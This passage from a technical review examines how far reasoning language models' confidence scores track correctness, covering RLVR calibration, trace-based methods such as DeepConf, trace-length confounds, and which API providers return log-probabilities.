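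Some models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on the correct decision token, and others with RLVR, writing a trace before each decision. The last column shows results with an extra loss on the decision token, which Yaldiz and colleagues propose as a remedy. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test set | Model | Before training | Supervised | RLVR | RLVR with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
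| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5% / 0.299 | 68.6% / 0.074 | 73.7% / 0.244 | 73.7% / 0.160 |
| | 4B | 77.0% / 0.210 | 79.1% / 0.088 | 81.8% / 0.170 | 79.2% / 0.129 |
| | 8B | 80.5% / 0.168 | 81.3% / 0.060 | 83.8% / 0.148 | 82.4% / 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.8% / 0.190 | 79.2% / 0.046 | 86.2% / 0.115 | 88.3% / 0.053 |
| | 4B | 88.4% / 0.107 | 89.8% / 0.048 | 92.8% / 0.067 | 93.7% / 0.019 |
| | 8B | 91.6% / 0.072 | 91.8% / 0.043 | 94.4% / 0.049 | 95.6% / 0.018 |
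| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2% / 0.162 | 83.7% / 0.035 | 87.8% / 0.122 | 88.6% / 0.087 |
| | 4B | 74.1% / 0.243 | 87.5% / 0.053 | 89.0% / 0.110 | 89.6% / 0.071 |
| | 8B | 81.8% / 0.173 | 88.1% / 0.039 | 88.8% / 0.107 | 88.5% / 0.071 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9% / 0.230 | 76.0% / 0.119 | 79.8% / 0.202 | 80.0% / 0.155 |
| | 4B | 80.9% / 0.182 | 86.2% / 0.083 | 87.8% / 0.122 | 87.6% / 0.089 |
| | 8B | 83.6% / 0.155 | 86.8% / 0.068 | 86.2% / 0.135 | 88.7% / 0.064 |
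| Mean | | 80.1% / 0.182 | 83.2% / 0.063 | 86.0% / 0.133 | 86.3% / 0.085 |

The models were already extremely overconfident before RLVR, although the paper's abstract says that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models". Their ECE was on average 91% of what an always-certain model with the same accuracy would have, and this rose to about 95% after RLVR. The ECE itself fell only because the models made fewer mistakes, as Yaldiz and colleagues also observe.

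Yaldiz and colleagues call the starting models "base" models, which in most papers means models with pretraining only, but the names they list, such as Qwen3-8B, belong to versions that Qwen had already post-trained. Qwen's pretrained versions have names ending in "-Base". The paper's appendix also treats the starting models as instruction-tuned. The experiment therefore shows that RLVR leaves existing overconfidence in place, but not what it would do to a calibrated model. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that RLVR would make such a model overconfident, because each rewarded trace also raises the probability of its decision token, but they haven't tested this.

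Supervised fine-tuning produced far better calibration, as the theory of cross-entropy predicts. But the supervised models also answered without a trace, so their answer-token probability was their answer-level probability. Some of their advantage may come from the lack of a trace, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the loss.

### Swapping the reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the starting models to check whether there were any calibrated traces for RLVR to reinforce. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. Rewarding some traces over others could do little for calibration because nearly all of them ended with a near-certain answer.

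A second experiment tested where this certainty comes from. The researchers took a question that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced the model's reasoning trace with one that had led to a different decision on another question in the same dataset. They then had the model decide again.

| Dataset | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

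The table gives the share of decisions that switched to the one the new trace supported. The switched decisions still had probabilities very close to 1, even though the reasoning concerned a different question. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token restates the trace's conclusion and gives no independent evidence of whether that conclusion is right.

The experiment is strong evidence that the trace influences the answer more than the question does. But it is an extreme test, because a trace that ends by naming an option makes that option easy to copy. It is weaker evidence about traces that hedge or leave two answers open, where the decision token might have a lower probability. The traces were also short, with at most 256 tokens per response during training, whereas reasoning models often write thousands.

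### Training the decision token directly

Changing the reward for whole traces seemed unable to fix the problem, so Yaldiz and colleagues added a loss on the decision token alone. The loss pushes the probability of a correct decision towards 1, and when the decision is wrong, it pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality. It never pushes the probability of the chosen option below those of the others, so the decision should still match the trace. The usual reinforcement learning applies to all the other tokens.

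The extra loss lowered the ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set, from a mean of 0.133 to 0.085, with almost no change in mean accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, for the 4B model on CommonsenseQA. Supervised fine-tuning gave a lower ECE in nine of the twelve cases, but its mean accuracy was three points lower.

The targets cause some overconfidence. If a model can't tell apart a group of two-option questions and its decisions on them are right 80% of the time, the average target for the chosen option is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A model that minimized the loss perfectly would therefore give that option a probability of 90%. With $K$ options and an accuracy of $q$, the optimum is $q + (1-q)/K$, so the bias shrinks as the number of options grows. A target of zero for wrong decisions would remove the bias, but the decision might then no longer match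 the trace.

Correcting the scores after training also improved calibration. Isotonic regression, fitted on part of the moderation data, reduced the 1.7B model's ECE on moderation from 0.122 to 0.048 after ordinary RLVR, and from 0.087 to 0.034 after RLVR with the extra loss. Yaldiz and colleagues report several measures of calibration but none of discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right decisions from wrong ones.

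### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing the same model's answers with and without a trace gives more direct evidence of what the trace does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the option letter in four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. This probability can therefore be informative without a trace, even after post-training. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compares direct answers with answers after reasoning in text-only models. Reasoning made the models more confident in the option they chose, and the increase was systematically larger when the option was wrong.

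The most detailed comparison covers vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested several confidence scores on four datasets. Some used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Another was agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. The main measure of how well each score ranked answers was the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

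The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B in three conditions: the ordinary chat model answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a separate version that Qwen trained to reason.

| Test set | Condition | Accuracy | Ranking by answer-token probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) | Direct | 79.3% | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| | Prompted | 76.2% | 0.231 | 0.264 |
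| | Reasoning-trained | 77.2% | 0.120 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | Direct | 55.9% | 0.525 | 0.436 |
| | Prompted | 52.1% | 0.241 | 0.478 |
| | Reasoning-trained | 56.0% | 0.110 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | Direct | 38.1% | 0.450 | 0.107 |
| | Prompted | 46.0% | 0.123 | 0.434 |
| | Reasoning-trained | 56.6% | 0.357 | 0.455 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | Direct | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
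| | Prompted | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| | Reasoning-trained | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

On every dataset, the answer-token probability was a better guide to correctness than agreement when models answered directly, but the reverse was true when they reasoned first. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model was the most accurate of the three, but its answer-token probability was no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

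Three more chat models, tested with and without a prompt to reason, gave similar results. Across all 16 pairs of model and dataset, including those with Qwen3-VL-8B, prompting for reasoning worsened the ranking by answer-token probability. It improved the ranking by agreement in 12 pairs and worsened it in the other four, all on the pet photographs, possibly because every trace starts from the same picture. If the model mistakes one breed for another, all its traces may repeat the mistake.

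Reasoning also made the answer-token probability less calibrated, raising its ECE in 13 of the 16 pairs, and made agreement better calibrated, lowering its ECE in all 16. Agreement was still poorly calibrated in some cases, with an ECE of 0.542 for Gemma 3 (4B) on MMMU-Pro-Vision. Welch and colleagues are right to recommend agreement for ranking answers, but developers should check the raw agreement share against known answers before showing it to users as a percentage.

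Another of the paper's scores averages the negative log-probabilities of ten sampled answers, each taken after its own trace, without checking whether the answers match. In the example with A and B, this score would be 0.01, close to complete certainty, although three traces in ten disagree with the rest. For the reasoning-trained model on MathVista, its prediction–rejection ratio was 0.036, against 0.767 for agreement, which also used ten samples. The extra samples generally helped only when the software compared their answers, but on MMMU-Pro-Vision the averaged log-probabilities ranked the same model's answers better than agreement did, at 0.556 against 0.455.

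### How the trace raises the answer's probability

Welch and colleagues' explanation, which they call implicit answer conditioning, is that the answer becomes easy to predict from the preceding text as the trace settles on a conclusion. In one of their examples, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2. The probability it assigned to 3 rose sharply as the trace converged on that answer and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

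An experiment on MathVista stopped reasoning traces at successive points and measured the probability of the answer that the model would eventually give. This probability rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Ranking answers by probability becomes less reliable when the rises vary for reasons unrelated to correctness and when the probabilities crowd together near 1. An identical rise for every answer would not have harmed the ranking.

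How often the trace mentions the answer seems to be one such reason. More mentions went with a higher answer-token probability, even among wrong answers. Trace length can't explain the inflation, because longer traces went with lower confidence. Agreement showed little relation to the number of mentions.

A masking test provides causal evidence. Welch and colleagues took traces that Qwen3-VL-8B generated for OK-VQA and replaced every mention of the final answer with a mask. They then recalculated the probability of the same answer, so accuracy couldn't change. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They used only questions whose trace contained the answer, so the figures differ slightly from those in the previous table.

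| Context before the answer | OK-VQA ranking | MathVista ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the trace recovered about 94% of the ranking quality lost because of the trace, but on MathVista it recovered only about 21%. A mathematical trace can determine the answer without stating it. For example, after "the sides are 3 and 4, so the area is half of 12", the next number is easy to predict. Copying explains most of the loss on short factual questions, but on mathematics the rest of the trace seems to matter more. Welch and colleagues also note that masking can damage the structure of a mathematical argument, which makes the MathVista result harder to interpret.

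The inflation is most extreme when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through and answer each of 200 MathVista questions several times, keeping its earlier reasoning and answers in the conversation. After one repetition, the log-probabilities of the answers rose towards 0, meaning probabilities near 100%. According to Welch and colleagues, the model had become more likely to repeat itself, not more accurate. An application that asks "are you sure?" in the same conversation and reads the probability of the new answer would therefore mostly measure repetition.

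### Traces that do not settle the answer

A finished trace doesn't always determine the answer as firmly as the swapping experiment suggests. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the final answer from completed traces, which came from three families of models on five mathematics benchmarks. They then added the words "The final answer is" and let the model complete the sentence with its most probable tokens. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of the traces that had led to right answers, but for only 24.7% of those that had led to wrong ones.

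If every trace determined its answer, both figures would be close to 100%. Many of the wrong answers must have followed traces from which the model could also have reached a different answer. If half the original answers in a set were right, a match would raise the chance of a right answer to 78%, and a mismatch would lower it to 14%.

This doesn't contradict the results for Qwen3, which came from short traces and a small set of options. In open-ended mathematics, a model can run through several candidate numbers without settling on one. The added words also change the context, which can itself affect an answer's probability. When different answers follow from one trace, at least some of them must have an answer-token probability well below 1, so the original log-probabilities may already have indicated some uncertainty. Yu and colleagues use the repeated answer as an additional signal, combined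 with the token probabilities. Their check requires a model that can continue from its own trace, so a developer can't run it when the provider hides the trace.

### Why reasoning can also make a model underconfident

Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. They measured a different quantity from the other studies, so their result does not necessarily conflict with the near-certainty found there. Their confidence score estimates the answer-level probability as the share of 50 samples that reached the most common answer. They compared this score with how often that answer was right.

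Suppose that 60% of a model's traces on a set of problems reach the right answer, while the rest contain different errors and lead to many different wrong answers. After each trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer that trace reached.

| Confidence score | Answer it applies to | Confidence | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | The answer from one trace | 0.99 | 0.60 | Overconfident by 0.39 |
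| Share of 50 samples | The leading answer | 0.60 | About 1.00 | Underconfident by 0.40 |

The same model is overconfident by one measure and underconfident by the other. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern in pretrained models on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. A vote among 50 traces is more accurate than a single trace because errors are scattered across different answers, so any one wrong answer rarely gets more votes than the right one. The share of 0.60 is too low as a confidence in the result of the vote, but it would be about right for the answer from one randomly chosen trace. A developer who uses agreement as a confidence score therefore has to decide whether the user will see the vote's answer or a single trace's answer before judging whether the score is calibrated.

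Pretrained models were well calibrated on the same sets of problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics wasn't the cause of the poor calibration. This fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which predicts calibration only when a model can estimate the distribution of its answers from the question alone.

The answer-level probability can also be too high. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mostly of competition-level problems. Overconfidence by this measure means that many separately sampled traces reached the same wrong answer. Drawing more samples would then give a more precise estimate of the answer-level probability but wouldn't bring that probability closer to the chance that the answer is right.

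## Confidence computed from the tokens of the reasoning trace

Once a trace has settled on an answer, the probability of the answer's tokens carries little information. But the model also computes a probability distribution for each of the thousands of tokens in the trace, and these distributions may be more spread out in passages where the next step of the reasoning was uncertain. Several methods try to detect such passages, though they may mostly measure the trace's length.

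### Deep Think with Confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced the best-known of these methods, DeepConf, to improve majority votes among many sampled traces. It starts from a score called token confidence. At each position $i$, the software takes the $k$ most probable next tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P_i(j)$$

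Later studies of the method set $k$ to 20. If $k$ is 4 and the top candidates have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, token confidence is 3.46. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.51. The score is higher in the first case because the unlikely candidates have very negative log-probabilities. It doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. It can be used to rank traces, but it can't be read as a percentage because it isn't the probability of any event.

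An average over the whole trace can hide a low-confidence passage. In a trace of 20,000 tokens, a stretch of 2,048 tokens with confidence 4 points below the rest lowers the average by only about 0.4. DeepConf therefore averages over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and scores the trace by its lowest window, the mean of its lowest 10% of windows, or its tail (the last 2,048 tokens).

In the offline version, the model finishes all its traces, and the software then keeps the 10% or 90% with the highest scores. Each remaining trace votes for its answer with a weight equal to its score. With 512 traces and the 10% setting, about 51 traces vote.

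The online version saves tokens by stopping low-confidence traces early. For each question, the model first completes 16 traces, and the lowest window score from each is used to set a threshold. In the 10% setting, only the top tenth of those traces would pass it. The software then stops any new trace as soon as its current window scores below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the vote weight or when the model has started 512 traces.

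The table shows results with the 10% setting on two competitions, AIME and HMMT. The offline column uses tail confidence, and the last column compares the online version with a majority vote among 512 complete traces.

| Model | Test | One trace | Majority of 512 | Offline | Online | Tokens saved online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
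| | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 83.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 66.8% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 43.8% |

The paper's abstract reports 99.9% accuracy and an 84.7% token saving in the same sentence, but the two figures come from different versions of the method. The offline version scored 99.9% but saves no tokens, and the online version scored 97.9%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is about one problem.

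### Sources of the gains and savings

Averaged over 23 combinations of model and test, a plain majority vote scored 83.0%. Weighting the votes by tail confidence without discarding any traces gave 83.2%, and keeping only the top 10% of traces gave 84.5%, so nearly all the gain came from filtering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 280 combinations of weighting method, test and model, with eight traces per question, and found none that significantly beat a plain majority vote. Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting had little chance to help.

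Filtering can also lower accuracy. Keeping only the top 10% of traces by tail confidence reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 82.6% to 75.7%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to questions on which the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. Keeping 90% is safer but gains very little. On multi-step web-browsing tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports a success rate of 43.8% for the best DeepConf variant on WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for majority voting.

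Much of the token saving comes from ending the sampling once the vote has settled. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, 512 complete traces per question took 200 million tokens. Cutting off weak traces reduced this to 140 million, and ending the sampling early reduced it further to 66 million. An ordinary majority vote could also stop when its answers agree, without using log-probabilities, but the majority vote in the table always used all 512 traces. The 84.7% therefore overstates what the confidence signal contributes.

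### Evidence from the shape of the confidence curve

The lowest window and the tail are hand-picked summaries of the curve of token confidence over a response. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict correctness from the curve alone, without the question or the text. Its input was up to 2,048 confidence values from the end of each trace. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, generated 128 traces per question for 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

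NeuralConf separated right traces from wrong ones better than tail confidence did on all three benchmarks. When the network received only 64 values at a time, those near the end of the trace were generally the most informative. Weighting votes by NeuralConf's scores raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Each benchmark had 300 test questions, so these gains amount to about two, one and two questions, respectively.

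In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average confidence in the first tenth of each trace's tokens from that in the last tenth. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-8B's confidence rose by an average of 0.97 in correct traces and fell by 1.29 in wrong ones. For gpt-oss-20B, it rose by 3.13 in correct traces and 1.74 in wrong ones, so a rise alone doesn't indicate a correct answer. Across four models and four competitions, a vote that used this difference scored 74.6%, against 72.9% for DeepConf's tail filter and 69.2% for a majority vote, all with 512 traces. In the two models tested with five to fifteen traces, the gain over a majority vote was between 0.7 and 2.7 points.

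Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning produces this pattern. Correct traces can take different routes but must end in the same answer, so rewarding them reinforces the ending more than the beginning. They derive this explanation from a deliberately simplified model of training, and it remains a hypothesis.

Signs of error may also appear early. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarised uncertainty curves by features such as their slope and average level in each third of the trace. Across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, classifiers trained on these features predicted correctness on GSM8K with an AUROC of up to 0.807, and up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, some of the models were barely above chance.

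A trace's confidence can also be computed from only its least probable tokens. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) averaged the probabilities of the least probable 10% of tokens in each trace, then had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning for qualities such as coherence and factuality. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the average grade was 72.2 out of 100 for the more confident half of its traces and 79.9 for the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the average grade fell from 81.5 for the more confident half to 69.7 for the most confident tenth, even though 79.3% of the answers in that tenth were correct, the highest share among the nine models tested.

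### Trace length as a rival explanation

Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found that, on problems a model solved only some of the time, wrong responses averaged about 5,500 tokens more than right ones for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 5,900 more for the 7B version. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) found that length ranked answers about as well as the confidence that models stated in words or numbers. The paper proposes length as a standard baseline because it takes no extra work to measure.

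A score based on the lowest window may only reflect this difference in length, because a longer trace has more chances to contain a low window. If each window independently had a 10% chance of falling below some level, a trace with three windows would contain at least one such window 27% of the time, and a trace with ten windows 65% of the time, whether or not the answer was right.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this explanation with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that Liu and colleagues used. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school problems from GSM8K. Mallappa compared right and wrong traces for the same problem, so that a score could not do well merely by separating easy problems from hard ones. The comparison excluded traces that reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

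| Ranking of traces | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length did better than the lowest window on MATH500 and about equally well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a straight line predicting the lowest-window score from the logarithm of length, then ranked the traces by their residuals. After this correction, the lowest window did no better than chance on either benchmark.

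A test within single traces supports the explanation. When Mallappa extended the examined portion of a MATH500 trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of its lowest window fell by 0.74 on average. When Mallappa shuffled the same confidence values, the fall was only 0.15. Averaging over 2,048 tokens smooths out rapid random changes, but real confidence drifts slowly enough that long dips remain. In an artificial curve with the same mix of slow and fast changes but otherwise random, the lowest window fell by 1.10, so the drift alone can produce a fall at least as large as the real one.

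Stopping weak traces early did no better than sampling fewer traces. On MATH500, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy with half the full compute, while the best early-stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, the two approaches were within 0.6 points of each other.

### How far the objection reaches

With length controlled for, the 95% interval for the AUROC on GSM8K is 0.463 to 0.575, which is fairly firm evidence that any signal is weak. On MATH500, only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers, and the interval is 0.372 to 0.607, so the test could have missed a useful signal.

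Controlling for length may also remove some real information, because uncertainty may both make a model write more and lower its token confidence. On these traces, a developer who knew the length would have learned nothing more about correctness from the lowest-confidence window, but low confidence could still be related to uncertainty.

DeepConf did well in tests by Fu and colleagues, who used models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on harder problems, whereas Mallappa used one model with 1.5 billion parameters. In Mallappa's data, 44% of the answered MATH500 traces and 75% of those for GSM8K were shorter than a single window, so their score was the same as their average confidence. The voting test on MATH500 also had almost no room for improvement. A vote among all 16 traces solved 92.0% of the problems, and at least one trace was right on 92.5%, so even perfect selection would have gained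 only one problem. Mallappa accepts that the results don't show that DeepConf fails on larger models and harder problems.

The argument about minimums doesn't apply to tail confidence, which always averages the last 2,048 tokens of a long trace and produced DeepConf's 99.9%. Tail confidence could still track length for other reasons, and in Mallappa's comparison, length ranked traces at least as well as every confidence score, including tail confidence. Wang and colleagues partly address this for larger models by splitting each question's 512 traces into a shorter half and a longer half. Their method kept its advantage in both, but lengths still vary within each half, so this control is weaker than Mallappa's.

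NeuralConf only partly addresses the objection. Its 64-token windows are all the same length, so longer traces don't have more chances to produce a low value, and the windows near the end were still informative. But confidence near the end could be lower in long traces, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare their network with length alone. They also computed AUROC across traces from different questions, so some of it may come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. A more convincing test would compare traces of similar length for the same question.

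Mallappa's own results offer some evidence that the curve contains information beyond length. Wrong traces had more rapid fluctuation from one token to the next. A classifier trained on the strength of slow and fast changes still had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K after the effect of length was removed, but only 0.509 on MATH500. A simpler score based on fast changes alone still had about 0.55 on both, but adding it to length didn't improve the ranking. The extra information was therefore too weak to be useful in this small model. Larger models need the same test to show how much of DeepConf's gain comes from length.

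Trace length also has weaknesses as a confidence signal. Althoubi found that its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where traces vary less in length. For all eight models, the AUROC was lower on new benchmarks than on the original one. Length also confounds signals that seem to measure doubt directly. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

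### Who can use these methods

DeepConf needs the probabilities of the top candidates at every position in the trace, and a provider that hides the trace doesn't return them. Wang and colleagues note that software for running open models supplies these probabilities but commercial APIs don't always. *SELFDOUBT* states that proprietary reasoning APIs give no access to the probabilities of reasoning tokens. The methods are therefore mainly useful to people who run open-weight models themselves.

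Even they may find that these methods use too many tokens for ordinary use. On AIME 2025, the full vote with GPT-OSS-120B took about 10.8 million tokens per problem, and the online version of DeepConf still took about 1.6 million. Providers have the log-probabilities of the traces they hide, so they could also use these methods on their own models and return a confidence score to customers without revealing the trace.

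## Which providers return log-probabilities, and why access is restricted

A customer's access to a model's log-probabilities depends on the provider, the model and the settings. OpenAI doesn't return them for GPT-6 Astra, and Google has stopped returning them for the Gemini 3 models. Both companies are also retiring older models that do return them. Neither company has said much about why, so any account of their motives is partly inference.

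### The record in late 2026

In the table, "reasoning off" means that reasoning effort is set to "none", which makes some OpenAI models answer without first writing a trace. The entries for Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek are based on their 2025 documentation and may be out of date.

| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Details |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | Up to 20 alternatives per token, but values are sometimes missing |
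| OpenAI: o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 | No | Requests produce an error |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | With reasoning off | Developers reported faults in early 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Reasoning can be off, but the model's guide doesn't mention log-probabilities |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Apparently with reasoning off | Developers must drop the request at any other effort |
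| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Reasoning is always on |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 | Unclear | Newer than OpenAI's guidance on GPT-6 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 | Yes, with interruptions | Google is phasing these models out |
| Google: Gemini 3 series | No | Some early versions returned them |
| Google: Gemini 4 | Unclear | The release note for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't mention them |
| Anthropic, Mistral | No (2025) | Their APIs had no such setting |
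| xAI | Yes (2025) | The API reference listed the setting |
| DeepSeek | Chat model only (2025) | The reasoning model returned an error |
| Open-weight models | Yes | In full for anyone who runs the model |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's earlier chat models return log-probabilities on request. Its 2023 guide gave a limit of five alternatives per token, and *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for one of its text APIs, gives a limit of 20. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are still available, but OpenAI has scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

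Log-probabilities first became unavailable with reasoning models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer pointed out that no reasoning model since o1-preview had returned them. GPT-5 and gpt-5-chat, a variant that doesn't reason, didn't return them either.

Log-probabilities became available again with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025 with reasoning off by default. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) presents this setting as a way to get faster responses and doesn't mention log-probabilities, but developers who requested them found that they worked.

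In January 2026, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the API stopped returning log-probabilities when the answer had to be in a fixed JSON format. GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a short prompt without the format and none for the same prompt with it. GPT-4.1 returned them even with the format.

By March, developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* were comparing results across models. One reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. A second developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These failures were probably bugs, because the API returns a different message for models that are not meant to return log-probabilities: "logprobs are not supported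 with reasoning models."

According to OpenAI's September 2026 changelog entry, GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a reasoning effort of "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings from any request with reasoning on. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons, so it can't return log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra can run with reasoning off, and the instruction implies that they then accept the settings, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

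OpenAI's *Model guidance* confirms that reasoning can be turned off for GPT-5.6 but does not mention log-probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra appears in an example request in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, but it is newer than the GPT-6 guidance. If it always reasons, as GPT-6 Astra does, the same rule would prevent it from returning log-probabilities.

GPT-5.1 runs with reasoning off by default, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the newer GPT-6 models that OpenAI recommends for most work default to medium effort, so a developer who upgrades without setting the effort may lose log-probabilities. Turning reasoning off restores them, but only for the answer the model gives without reasoning.

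### Google

Google offered log-probabilities widely for a short time. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on 16 July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, and told developers that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". This oversold the feature, because log-probabilities show which tokens were likely but not why.

Around 24 October 2025, developers using the Gemini API began to get errors when they requested log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several reported that the same code had worked the day before, and none had seen an announcement. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned the values, and so did Gemini 2.5 Pro through Vertex AI. One developer, who had used the feature for almost a year, said it had repeatedly stopped working and then resumed on both services.

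Vertex AI had returned log-probabilities for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but in early 2026 a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it too had started rejecting requests for them. Another developer added that log-probabilities had just stopped working for Gemini 2.5 as well.

Gemini 2.5 later regained support for log-probabilities. In summer 2026, J_Kvt wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature worked perfectly with Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed with the two newer models on both services. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that it was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

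Google Cloud now lists four Gemini 4 models: Neon, Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon. Google's release note for Gemini 4 Argon (2026) doesn't mention log-probabilities, so developers have to test these models themselves.

Access to the older Gemini models that return log-probabilities is narrowing. In September 2026, Google limited Gemini 2.5 on the Gemini API to customers who had already used it, while promising to keep serving it "until further notice". *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), from the release-note aggregator Releasebot, includes a 1 December notice that Google will deprecate the Gemini 2.5 models and automatically reroute requests for them. If those requests go to a Gemini 3 model, software that depends on log-probabilities will stop working without any change to its code.

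### Other providers

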